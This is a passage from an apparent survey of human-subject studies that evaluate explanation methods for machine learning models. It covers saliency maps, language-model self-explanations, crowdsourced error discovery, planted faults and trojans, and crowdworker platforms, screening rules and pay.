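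Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 5.2. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) used the study's human scores to check simulated participants, a substitute for human ones that a later section discusses.

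### Wolves, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so they could have improved through practice. Practice could have inflated the gain for any one method, but it doesn't explain why LIME did better than the others, since everyone had the same practice. Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by using different participants for each condition.

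The team recruited 1,150 people on MTurk for three image tasks. After screening, about 240 remained for each task, split into eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw saliency maps made with different methods, and one saw no maps. The last group saw maps of visually conspicuous regions, computed without the classifier. This control tests whether any map at all makes people look more carefully.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, plus maps if their group had them, and then predicted the outputs for seven new images shown without maps. They could look back at the examples, which avoided the memory problem that some of Hase and Bansal's participants had reported.

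The first task used the biased classifier of wolves and huskies. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used ResNet-50's errors on kit foxes and red foxes. In the first and third tasks, half of the classifier's outputs were wrong. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three rounds.

| Task | No maps | Maps made without the classifier | Best of the six methods | Gain of the best method |
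|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% (GradCAM) | 20.9 points |
| Leaf families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | 9.8 points |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% (plain gradient) | 0.1 points |

Picking the best of six methods after seeing the results makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Still, three methods were significantly better than no maps for the wolves and three for the leaves, while none helped with the foxes. Only SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image, helped significantly with both the wolves and the leaves. GradCAM, the best method for the wolves, had no significant effect on the leaves.

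Colin and colleagues report the ratio of people's accuracy with explanations to their accuracy without them. For the wolves, GradCAM's ratio is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. The same gain in points produces a higher ratio when the starting accuracy is lower. A ten-point gain gives a ratio of 1.20 if people start at 50% and 1.13 if they start at 80%, so the difference in points is easier to compare across tasks.

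The researchers also say that the maps made without the classifier reduced accuracy, and conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The table supports this only weakly, because accuracy was three to four points lower in two tasks but slightly higher in the third, and groups of 30 could differ that much by chance. The control does show that people didn't improve just from having a map to look at.

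### Whether explanations make people believe wrong predictions

A user who can't predict a model's output may still want to know whether to accept it. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) examined this in *HIVE*, using 19 MTurk studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for a prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They weren't told the predicted label, so they had to rely on the explanation.

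Participants who saw GradCAM maps of birds accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The other three methods were classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs. Participants accepted between 54% and 63% of the wrong predictions from these three classifiers.

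Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations encourage trust even in wrong predictions. But no group judged the predictions without explanations. The researchers left out such a group because it would have had no relevant information. That makes 50% a sensible benchmark for accuracy, but we can't infer from it how often people would have said "correct" without explanations. In the study with cats and horses, where half the participants saw no maps, participants expected the classifier to get 67.3% of the photographs right, but it got only 42.9% right. The HIVE results therefore show that explanations do little to stop people believing wrong predictions, but not whether explanations cause the belief.

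In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the label they thought was correct, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With GradCAM maps of birds, they scored 71.2% when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. This gap is consistent with maps for correct predictions looking more coherent. But the maps were almost no help when the classifier was wrong, which is when a user most needs to overrule it.

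The researchers also asked participants which of the four labels the classifier had chosen. BagNet's maps leaked the answer, because BagNet always chooses the label whose map contains the most evidence, shown in red. Participants still identified the chosen label only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% of the time when it was wrong, apparently because the four maps looked too similar for them to tell which contained the most evidence.

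The low scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may be partly due to how Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values and split the prototypes by class, so participants did not follow the classifiers' actual decision process. Kim and colleagues made such changes because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot studies. ProtoTree, for example, has 511 decision nodes. Their scores are for untrained people using simplified explanations, and experts using the originals might score differently.

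### Why the results conflict

The effects range from a gain of about 21 points for the wolves to a loss of 10 points for mislabelled photographs. The studies differ in so many ways that comparing their averages explains little. Comparing the wolves, leaves and foxes is more useful, because Colin and colleagues used the same procedure and the same six methods for all three. The classifier and its task changed, and the gain fell from 21 points to nothing.

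One reason is how easily people can already guess the outputs. Shen and Huang's workers identified the model's wrong label 73% to 81% of the time without help, far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the maps had less room to help and could interfere with a strategy that already worked. Explanations don't necessarily help when outputs are hard to guess, however, since people also found the foxes hard to predict.

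It matters more whether the model's errors follow a pattern that a person can put into words. The rule "wolf if there is snow" predicts both the right and the wrong outputs of the biased classifier, and people can guess it from a few maps that highlight the snow. The same is true of the classifier that relied on "Posting". Researchers choose a favourable case when they plant a single fault in a model and then show that explanations reveal it. ResNet-50's confusion of two fox species may follow no such rule, or one that depends on several subtle cues.

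Training trials give people a chance to find the rule. Colin and colleagues' participants studied 15 examples with the classifier's outputs, and with GradCAM maps their accuracy on the wolves rose from 78% in the first round to 86% in the second. Shen and Huang's workers had to interpret unfamiliar maps without such examples. But training can't fully account for the different results, because the participants who studied the foxes had the same number of examples and learned nothing useful from the maps.

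Colin and colleagues think the main obstacle is that a saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier but not which feature of that part mattered. For the wolves, the location is enough, because a highlighted background is obviously snow or grass. If the map highlights a fox's ears, participants still don't know whether the ears' width, shape or colour mattered, and the other species has ears too. The researchers tested this idea by using software to measure how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more similar.

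The measurements cover six methods on three tasks, but they provide less evidence than 18 independent measurements would, because the six methods on each task share the same images and classifier. The wolf task also had a planted fault, unlike the fox task. A better test would keep the classifier and its errors the same and add a description of what was in the highlighted region. Colin and colleagues did rule out one simpler explanation, that more faithful maps are more helpful. A standard measure of faithfulness, based on deleting the highlighted pixels, didn't predict which maps would help, and some of the maps with the best scores were among the least useful.

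### Predicting language models from their own explanations

Language models can say what they supposedly took into account, which in principle solves the problem of where and what. But people may still not be able to use these explanations to predict a model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

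The researchers had language models write altered versions of yes-or-no questions. MTurk workers, who first had to get nine of 11 questions right in a qualification test, then read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and judged what answer these implied for each altered question. Three workers judged every question. They could use common sense to fill gaps, but had to stick to the explanation where it applied. If it implied no answer, the question didn't count. The score is

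precision = (questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer) / (questions with an implied answer)

Precision averaged about 80%. GPT-4's explanations were 5.5 points more precise than GPT-3.5's. It made no clear difference whether a model wrote its reasoning before answering or explained the answer afterwards, although only reasoning written first could have influenced the answer.

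As a check on the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. The test can therefore detect very bad explanations, but it doesn't measure how much good ones help, because no group predicted the answers without an explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a well-informed person who expected correct answers might have predicted nearly as well without the explanations, though the altered questions may have been easier or harder than the originals.

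Workers also rated how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), while different workers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models more predictable. Each explanation's precision was measured with only a few questions, which would make a weak relationship hard to see, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

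*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two phases to compare people's predictions with and without a model's explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares a model's own written reasons with sentences that report computed importance scores, and tests which help to predict the model's output on altered inputs. This comparison matters because a model's own reasons can be fluent but unconnected to its computation, whereas importance scores at least start from a measurement of the model.

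A reader can correctly predict a model's answer without knowing which part of the written reasoning mattered. Levy and colleagues' participants, as described earlier, did little better than chance at picking out the step that mattered. Chen and colleagues' test can miss this misunderstanding because a reader who picks the wrong step can still infer the right answer to a related question, as long as that step and the one that mattered point to the same answer.

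## Using crowdworkers to find a model's errors

The researchers in the experiment with wolves and huskies knew what was wrong with the classifier because they had built the fault into it. With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows in advance what it gets wrong or why. Crowdworkers can help find these errors and their causes by naming what they see in a picture or guessing why the model mislabelled it. Researchers then have to check their answers against the model's behaviour.

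### Naming what a saliency map marks

Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, used crowdworkers to find out which concepts an image classifier relies on. Their method, SECA, has five steps:

1. A program computes saliency maps for a few hundred photographs. The researchers used SmoothGrad.
2. Workers draw boxes around whatever they recognise in the marked regions and name it, adding attributes such as colour. If a map marks a woman's hair, a worker might enter "hair", "long" and "black".
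3. Software corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings, such as "belly" and "stomach".
4. The researchers arrange the words in a table, with one row per photograph and one column per concept. A cell contains 1 if workers named the concept in the marked region and 0 if they didn't.
5. The researchers test which concepts go together with the labels that the classifier predicted.

They measure the strength of each association with Cramér's V, which for a concept that is either present or absent is

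V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the number of photographs and χ² measures how far the counts are from what they would be if concept and label were unrelated. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs "blue jay" and 100 "other", and workers name a branch in 60 of the first group and 20 of the second. If branches had nothing to do with the label, there would be about 40 in each group. Here χ² is 33.3 and V is 0.41.

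People can also use the table to ask about combinations of features. For a classifier of ambulances and vans, a side view with a coloured stripe was associated with "ambulance", and a side view with a visible chassis was associated with "van".

To validate SECA, Balayn and colleagues planted misleading cues in photographs of pedestrians and trained classifiers to sort them by gender. In one version, the women's photographs were stamped with a date and the men's with a date and a time. SECA ranked "hour" and "minute" first, with a V of 0.93. When only the combination of a stamp's colour and type distinguished the two groups, SECA still ranked the right combinations first, with a V of about 0.6.

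In these tests, the researchers annotated the saliency maps themselves, so the results show what SECA can do with careful annotators. They tested MTurk workers separately, on a classifier of lobsters, great white sharks and tench (a freshwater fish). At the finest level of detail, only 48% of the concepts from the workers' annotations matched one of the researchers' concepts, and the workers recovered 61% of the researchers' concepts. At the coarsest level, these figures were 57% and 100%.

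The researchers blame much of the mismatch on vocabulary, since workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". The figures also compare two groups of annotators, either of which could be wrong about the classifier. The workers did find the main background cues that the researchers expected: water for sharks, grass and trees for tench, and plates for lobsters.

### What is lost when the map is wrong

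SECA's workers describe only the regions marked on the map, so if the map leaves out a cue that the classifier uses, the table will have no column for that cue.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a classifier recognises ambulances by their stripes alone, but the saliency maps also mark the flashing lights. Workers will correctly name the lights, and the statistical test will show a strong association, because most ambulances have flashing lights and most vans don't. More photographs or more careful workers would only make the false conclusion that the classifier uses the lights look more certain.

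Balayn and colleagues saw a mild case of this in the pedestrian photographs. "Coat" was significantly associated with the label because coats appeared next to the planted text, in 13% of the women's photographs and 2% of the men's. Its V was 0.19, and the researchers regard concepts below 0.2 as outliers or noise. That threshold removes weak associations, but the ambulance lights would score well above it.

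In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how well saliency maps distinguish cues that a classifier uses from cues that are only visible. They trained some classifiers to rely on a text tag in the image and others not to, then tested both kinds on images with the tag. They scored how closely each saliency map matched an ideal map that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The table gives the results for SmoothGrad, the method that SECA used.

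| Task | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

On two of the three tasks, the maps matched the ideal map almost equally well whether or not the classifier used the tag. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both a map and the ideal map, but a worker looking at the map would probably name the tag in either case.

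An association in SECA's table is therefore a reason to run a further test. A researcher could edit the flashing lights out of the ambulance photographs and count how many predictions change.

### Disagreement with people is not an error

A model can use different parts of a picture from the ones people choose and still be right. A reader of SECA's results may therefore be wrong to suspect a fault when a classifier uses plates to recognise lobsters, even though people would look at the claws.

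*Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) compared how people and three neural networks identify objects in 300 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 50 segments. Workers on FigureEight, a crowdsourcing platform, saw each photograph with its label and clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important. The researchers ranked the same segments for each network using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part of an input contributes to the output.

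Other workers then tried to guess the object as the segments appeared one at a time, in either the order people had chosen or the order for one of the networks.

| Order of the segments | Photographs recognised within five segments | Photographs recognised in all |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet | 62 | 222 |
| Inception | 21 | 236 |
| VGG | 16 | 244 |

Workers recognised nearly twice as many photographs within five segments with Inception-ResNet's order as with the order people had chosen. For a photograph of women in kimonos, people had clicked on the kimonos, while the network's top segments also included faces and hands. Over the whole task, however, the advantage was small. On easy photographs, workers needed 8.7 segments on average with the network's order and 9.6 with the human order. On difficult ones, they needed 14.3 and 14.6 respectively.

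The comparison was also somewhat unfair to people. The first group of workers already knew the object's name when they chose the segments that helped them identify it, and nobody asked them to choose segments that would help someone else guess it. Zhang and colleagues add that people may use more context than they realise. The totals in the last column are harder to interpret because SHAP ranked nearly all the segments for VGG but fewer for the other two networks, and the unranked segments appeared in random order.

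The researchers selected photographs that all three networks classified correctly. People chose more than 80% of Inception's top five segments but fewer than half of VGG's, so VGG labeled these photographs correctly while using many segments that people didn't consider important. Its cues may fail on other photographs, and it was the least accurate of the three networks on ImageNet as a whole. But to call a cue an error, a researcher has to show that it produces wrong labels in situations where people will use the model, for example on photographs of lobsters that aren't on plates.

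People can also disagree about which label is right. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) collected 19 ratings for each of 10,668 pairs of images and labels, from people in the United States, India and Canada, on whether the label applied to the image. For 8,326 pairs, 14 people were also asked whether a machine had been correct to give the image that label. A classifier that labels a painting of a bird "bird" is wrong only if the label excludes paintings. When raters split evenly on such a case, the researcher has to decide what the label means before counting an error.

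### From a worker's guess to an error rate

Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, started from outputs that were clearly wrong. They trained a classifier that was over 99% accurate at detecting whether a person in a portrait was wearing glasses. They then showed MTurk workers portraits it had misclassified and asked for a sentence on why it might have failed. Each worker described three portraits for $1, and the researchers collected 163 failure reports.

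The program Deblinder displays phrases from the reports on a map, with similar phrases close together. Ten people with machine learning experience used it to look for patterns in the model's errors. Seven suspected that thin, clear or missing frames caused errors, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected something covering the eyes.

This agreement doesn't confirm the suspicions, since all ten read the same reports. The workers had also seen only failures. Suppose a quarter of the reports correctly mention clear frames. This tells the developer how many errors involve clear frames, but not how often clear frames lead to an error. The second figure is

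error rate with clear frames = (overall error rate) × (share of errors with clear frames) / (share of all portraits with clear frames)

If a classifier fails on 1% of people who wear glasses, and crowdworkers report clear frames in 25% of those failures, its error rate for clear frames depends on how common they are. If 5% of all glasses wearers have clear frames, the rate is 1% × 25% / 5% = 5%. If 25% have them, the rate is 1%, the same as for other glasses wearers, and the reports only reflect how common clear frames are.

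Deblinder includes two ways to test the workers' guesses. In one, the developer searches the web for new portraits of people with clear frames, runs the classifier on them and calculates the error rate. These portraits may differ from the original ones in quality or pose, so the developer should compare this rate with the rate on portraits of people with dark frames found in the same way.

Even a high error rate might have another cause. For example, Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the people with clear frames might all be wearing their glasses low on the face. In the second test, the developer therefore darkens only the frames in a portrait and checks whether the classifier now detects the glasses.

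The researchers report how many users proposed each explanation, but not the classifier's error rate for each one. They tested the main suspicions together by retraining the classifier with extra images. One version got 673 images showing the suspected problems, such as clear frames and covered faces, and another got 644 images of people with and without glasses. The first version did better on the test set at almost every size of the original training set, although the benefit shrank as that set grew. This is good evidence that the users' reports were useful, but it doesn't show which suspicion was right.

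Workers' reports are more reliable when they describe how a model failed than when they explain why. Cabrera and colleagues also collected 55 reports on a model that writes captions for photographs of animals. "Frisbee" came up often, because the model described many standing dogs as holding a frisbee whether or not there was one. Anyone can check such a report by looking at the photograph and the caption. A report that blames clear frames is a guess about the model's internal workings, which the worker can't see.

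### Faults planted on purpose

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they can score people's diagnoses against a known answer. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

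Some classifiers were trained on photographs with misleading backgrounds, and others on data with some wrong labels. The median ratings for three kinds of saliency map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier; 2, 2 and 3 for one trained on misleading backgrounds; and 1, 2 and 1 for one trained with wrong labels.

Participants rejected the classifier with wrong labels most firmly, but mainly because they saw its wrong predictions. They also relied on the predictions to reject a classifier whose top layer the researchers had reset. A classifier that relies on the background can still label most photographs correctly, so its predictions may not reveal this flaw. Participants needed the maps to judge that classifier, and many were unsure. Most said the map didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier.

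The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. It added two useful comparisons by showing some participants only the classifier's predictions and telling some that the classifier might rely on a misleading cue. To confirm each fault, the researchers added the cue to images that the classifier had given another label. They called the classifier faulty if it then gave more than 85% of these images the label associated with the cue, and sound if it did so for no more than 10%.

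Besides SmoothGrad, participants saw explanations from TCAV, which measures how much a label depends on concepts the user supplies, and from influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same kind of five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
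|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is fair if the aim is to get people to reject a faulty classifier, because only participants with both TCAV and a warning did so. But without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound one's at 4, so they made people somewhat more doubtful of the faulty classifier alone. With influence functions, people gave both classifiers the same rating, so the method made them more cautious without helping them tell the classifiers apart.

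Both studies report median ratings, which can't be converted into detection rates. A median of 3 could come from a group in which nearly half the people found the cue and rejected the classifier, or from one in which everyone was undecided. A clearer test would ask participants to name the cue. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, the share of students who mentioned snow rose from 44% to 93% after they saw the explanations, so the explanations account for at most 49 percentage points. A study that asks people to accept or reject models should also report how often they reject sound ones, because a participant who rejects every model will also reject every faulty one.

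*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) used trojans, which are hidden responses that someone deliberately trains into a model. A particular trigger in the image, such as a small patch, makes the model give a wrong output. Ordinary test photographs and their saliency maps won't reveal a trojan unless the photographs contain the trigger. Feature synthesis tools avoid this problem by generating images that elicit a particular output from the model, and these images may resemble the trigger.

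The researchers planted 12 trojans of three types and judged tools by how well they helped people discover the triggers. They tested seven existing synthesis tools and developed two more. The synthesis tools did better than saliency methods even though they used less information, but the researchers still saw much room for improvement. Because the trigger is known in studies like this, researchers can measure how often people find it and compare that rate with chance.

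### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults are usually simpler than faults that models pick up by accident. In the 2022 study, each faulty classifier relied heavily on one cue associated with one label. A cue learned by accident may affect only some predictions, and a model may rely on several such cues at once.

Researchers also tend to plant cues that people can see and name. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the backgrounds instead of adding a tag or stripes, the saliency maps didn't reliably reveal the fault, even to someone who knew what to look for. They cite a real classifier of hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. A crowdworker could study heat maps of those X-rays without thinking of the scanner, and one who did notice an unexpected cue might need medical knowledge to tell whether it was a legitimate sign of the fracture.

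Researchers therefore learn more when people miss a planted fault than when they find it. People who miss a strong cue that changes more than 85% of the predictions will probably miss weaker cues of the same kind, but even those who find it may miss natural faults that are weaker or harder to see. Some natural cues may be easier to find, however, because they are familiar, as snow was to the students. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image classifiers and leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data.

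## Recruiting, paying and screening participants

Researchers ran most of the crowd studies described so far on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), and nobody can now repeat them with the same pool of workers. MTurk stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026 and told existing ones that the change would not affect them. Less than a month later, it announced in a homepage banner that it would close on 30 September, which gave existing customers about 35 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Requesters can see their transaction history until 28 January 2027, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), so anyone who may need an old study's payment records should download them before then.

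A researcher who repeats an MTurk study on another platform tests different people at a later date. If the result differs, the original finding may have been wrong, or the new participants may be better or worse at the task. Repeating a condition from the original study helps to separate these explanations. For example, someone testing new image models could also retest one of the nine models that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. If the new participants score about the same on that model as the MTurk workers did, the two pools are probably comparable on this task. The problem is smaller for annotation, because the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on who labels it.

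The closest replacements are Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect, which each have their own pool of participants. Market research panels such as Qualtrics and Lucid can reach more varied people, but the company decides what participants earn, and studies often can't last more than about 20 minutes. Laboratory studies let the researcher watch people work and answer their questions, but they are slow, and the groups can be small, as in Borowski and colleagues' experiments.

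### Data quality on different platforms

MTurk's data seems to have been better in the platform's early years. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* (Cohen, Lempert and colleagues, 2026) cites an early study that found no difference in quality between MTurk and Prolific. Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) compared four waves of MTurk data from before, during and after the summer of 2018, and found a decline that began that summer. During the summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed checks on their answers, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening the data reduced these problems.

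Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, recruited 2,729 people from MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and a pool of undergraduates. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read. The researchers then worked out what each platform really cost:

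cost per usable participant = (payment + platform fee) / (share of participants who are usable)

The researchers paid each participant $0.96 on both MTurk and Prolific. MTurk's 20% fee raised the cost per participant to $1.15, and the researchers put the cost per usable participant at $4.36, which implies that only about 26% were usable. Prolific's 30% fee raised the cost per participant to $1.25, but the cost per usable participant was $1.90, which implies that about two thirds were usable.

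CloudResearch did nearly as well as Prolific in this study, at $2.00, although its participants were also MTurk workers. It selected them with its MTurk Toolkit, which filtered MTurk's pool. MTurk therefore still had many careful workers, but researchers needed a good way to find them. That way of recruiting ended with MTurk, and the $2.00 figure is weak evidence about Connect, which recruits different people.

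Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, compared Connect, Prolific and MTurk by giving participants 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. For this pair, the correlation was −0.56 on Connect and −0.48 on Prolific, but +0.46 on MTurk. Kay attributes the positive correlation to many careless workers giving the same or nearly the same answer to one statement after another.

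Screening only partly helped. Kay excluded people who answered in under two seconds per statement, gave the same answer to more than half of the statements in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. These checks removed 47% of the MTurk sample, yet two thirds of the pairs were still positively correlated. In another MTurk sample, he admitted only workers who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%, but the same checks removed 61% of them.

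Approval rates are a poor filter because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, academic researchers are usually expected to pay everyone who finishes a study. A careless worker can therefore keep a high approval rate.

Two more comparisons favour Prolific. OConnel and colleagues (2025) screened about 350 people from each platform for attention, speed and consistency. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* counted how many of three attention checks each person passed.

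| Study | Measure | MTurk | Prolific | CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and colleagues | Cost per usable participant | $4.36 | $1.90 | $2.00 (MTurk Toolkit) |
| Kay | Contradictory pairs with a clear negative correlation | 0 of 27 | 23 of 27 | 21 of 27 (Connect) |
| OConnel and colleagues | Participants with high-quality data | 10% | 43% | – |
| *Evaluating mobile-based data collection* | Attention checks passed, out of 3 | 2.28 | 2.79 | – |

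The ranking is consistent, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. The share of usable participants on Prolific also ranges from 43% to about two thirds, so a researcher can't assume that they will be attentive.

Some of the research comparing recruitment platforms comes from people with a stake in the result. Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research*, ran two studies with about 4,000 participants in total. In the first, which used no filters, only Prolific did well on every measure. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021), a response to an earlier version of the paper, pointed out that most of the paper's authors were affiliated with Prolific. According to Douglas and colleagues, one was the company's chief executive. The CloudResearch team also objected that Peer and colleagues had switched off many of CloudResearch's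 quality filters. In the second study, which used filters, CloudResearch also did well, while MTurk still did badly. Douglas and colleagues had no ties to any platform and reached much the same ranking, so the conflict of interest probably doesn't explain the result.

Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, dispute the most pessimistic estimates. One study found that only 2.6% of its MTurk participants were usable, a figure they call unusually low and argue reflects a widespread misunderstanding of how to use the platform. The image studies partly support them. In the pilot described earlier, MTurk workers who looked for familiar concepts in photographs had an error rate of roughly 13%, which would be hard to achieve if three quarters of them had been clicking carelessly. That task, however, differs from filling in a long personality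 questionnaire.

The harm that careless workers do also depends on the task. In a forced choice between two images in random positions, someone who clicks without looking is right half the time. If a share c of the participants in each group do this, then

observed gain = (1 − c) × real gain

If 25% of answers are careless, an explanation that raises accuracy by 20 points appears to raise it by only 15. Careless answers therefore can't explain the large gain that Colin, Fel and colleagues found with the wolves on MTurk, but they could hide a small gain in a study that found none. Careless ratings, however, can make a bad explanation look good. A worker who gives every explanation a 4 rates the bad ones as highly as the good ones, and several such workers will appear to agree.

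### Choosing the screening rules

In their study of six vision transformers, Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people on Prolific, all native English speakers who reported no visual impairment and used a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers analysed the answers of the 377 who met three conditions:

- They passed at least four of six practice trials.
- They answered all four catch trials correctly.
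- They finished within three standard deviations of the average time.

These rules removed about 14% of participants. In the earlier MTurk studies, Zimmermann and colleagues kept 58% of their responses, and Colin, Fel and colleagues kept about 63% of the people they recruited. The rules differed between studies, so the higher retention can't be attributed entirely to the platform.

If guessers have an even chance of being right on each trial, 34% of them would get at least four of the six practice trials right, 6% would get all four catch trials right, and only about 2% would do both. But requiring four correct catch trials would also exclude about 19% of careful participants, if they get one catch trial in 20 wrong on average. Allowing one mistake on the catch trials would keep 99% of these careful participants and let about 11% of guessers pass both checks.

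The time limit probably removes few people who rush. If the average time is 12 minutes and the standard deviation is 4, the limits are 0 and 24 minutes, so nobody can finish fast enough to be excluded. The limit does remove people who left the page open while they did something else. A minimum time per question, like Kay's two seconds, is a better test for rushing.

Attentive people can fail a badly worded attention check. Douglas and colleagues describe a survey that asked people to respond to the statement "All my friends are aliens". One participant replied that we're all aliens if there is other life out there, which wasn't the expected answer but showed that they had thought about the statement. A catch trial also can't be so easy that a language model can pass it for the worker (see the next section).

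### How exclusions can create a difference

Practice trials test ability as well as attention. When researchers exclude people who fail practice trials, the results describe only people who can do the task, and the average score rises. That may be acceptable if the researchers report the exclusions. Exclusions are more dangerous when what is being tested affects who fails.

Suppose 100 people study saliency maps and 100 don't. Half of each group is skilled and gets 80% of the test questions right, and the other half is unskilled and gets 60% right. Both groups average 70%, so the maps make no difference. But the maps are confusing, so 30 unskilled people in the group with maps fail the practice trials, compared with 10 in the other group.

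| | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people kept (80% correct) | 50 | 50 |
| Unskilled people kept (60% correct) | 20 | 40 |
| Average before exclusions | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Average after exclusions | 74.3% | 71.1% |

The maps now appear to raise accuracy by three points, although they helped nobody and confused some people. Researchers can prevent this by using practice trials without maps to screen people before assigning them to a group. If they have to screen afterwards, they should report how many people they dropped from each group and the result with everyone included.

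Researchers should also set their screening rules before they see the results. Colin and colleagues could have required three, four or five correct practice trials, allowed no, one or two mistakes on the catch trials, and set the time limit at two, three or four standard deviations. Each choice is defensible, and together they give 27 versions of the analysis. A researcher who tried them all could report the one in which their preferred method did best, perhaps without intending to mislead. Colin and colleagues describe their rules as pre-specified. Kay went further and registered his plans for all four of his studies on a public website, where readers can check the date and wording.

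### What workers earn

Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes, or about $16 an hour. For 440 people, this comes to roughly $1,300 before Prolific's fee, or about ten cents for each of the 13,400 responses analysed.

Pay per task is harder to judge. In Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison of neuron descriptions, a page of 15 photographs cost the researchers 6 cents, including MTurk's fee. If the fee was 20%, the worker received 5 cents and would have had to finish the page in about 11 seconds to earn $16 an hour, which is less than a second per photograph. A worker who spent a minute on the page would have earned $3 an hour, and taking extra time to look up "ground beetle", as workers were advised to do, would have lowered that rate.

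Hernandez and colleagues paid workers 8 cents per description, so a worker would have had to finish one every 36 seconds to earn even $8 an hour.

Such rates were common on MTurk, which required only one cent per task. Kay cites a 2016 Pew Research Center report in which 61% of tasks paid less than 10 cents and 52% of workers estimated that they earned less than $5 an hour, but notes that other researchers have questioned these findings. He recommends paying at least the minimum wage.

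The newer platforms set minimum pay, which Kay gives as $8.00 an hour on Prolific and $6.50 on Connect. Oikarinen and colleagues' study used 12,000 pages of photographs and cost $720. It would cost about $2,080 at Prolific's minimum, or about $4,160 at $16 an hour, assuming one minute per page and a 30% fee. Both figures are well below the $108,000 that the researchers estimated the study would have cost, even at MTurk's rates, without their more efficient methods. Choosing the images carefully therefore saves far more than underpaying the people who label them.

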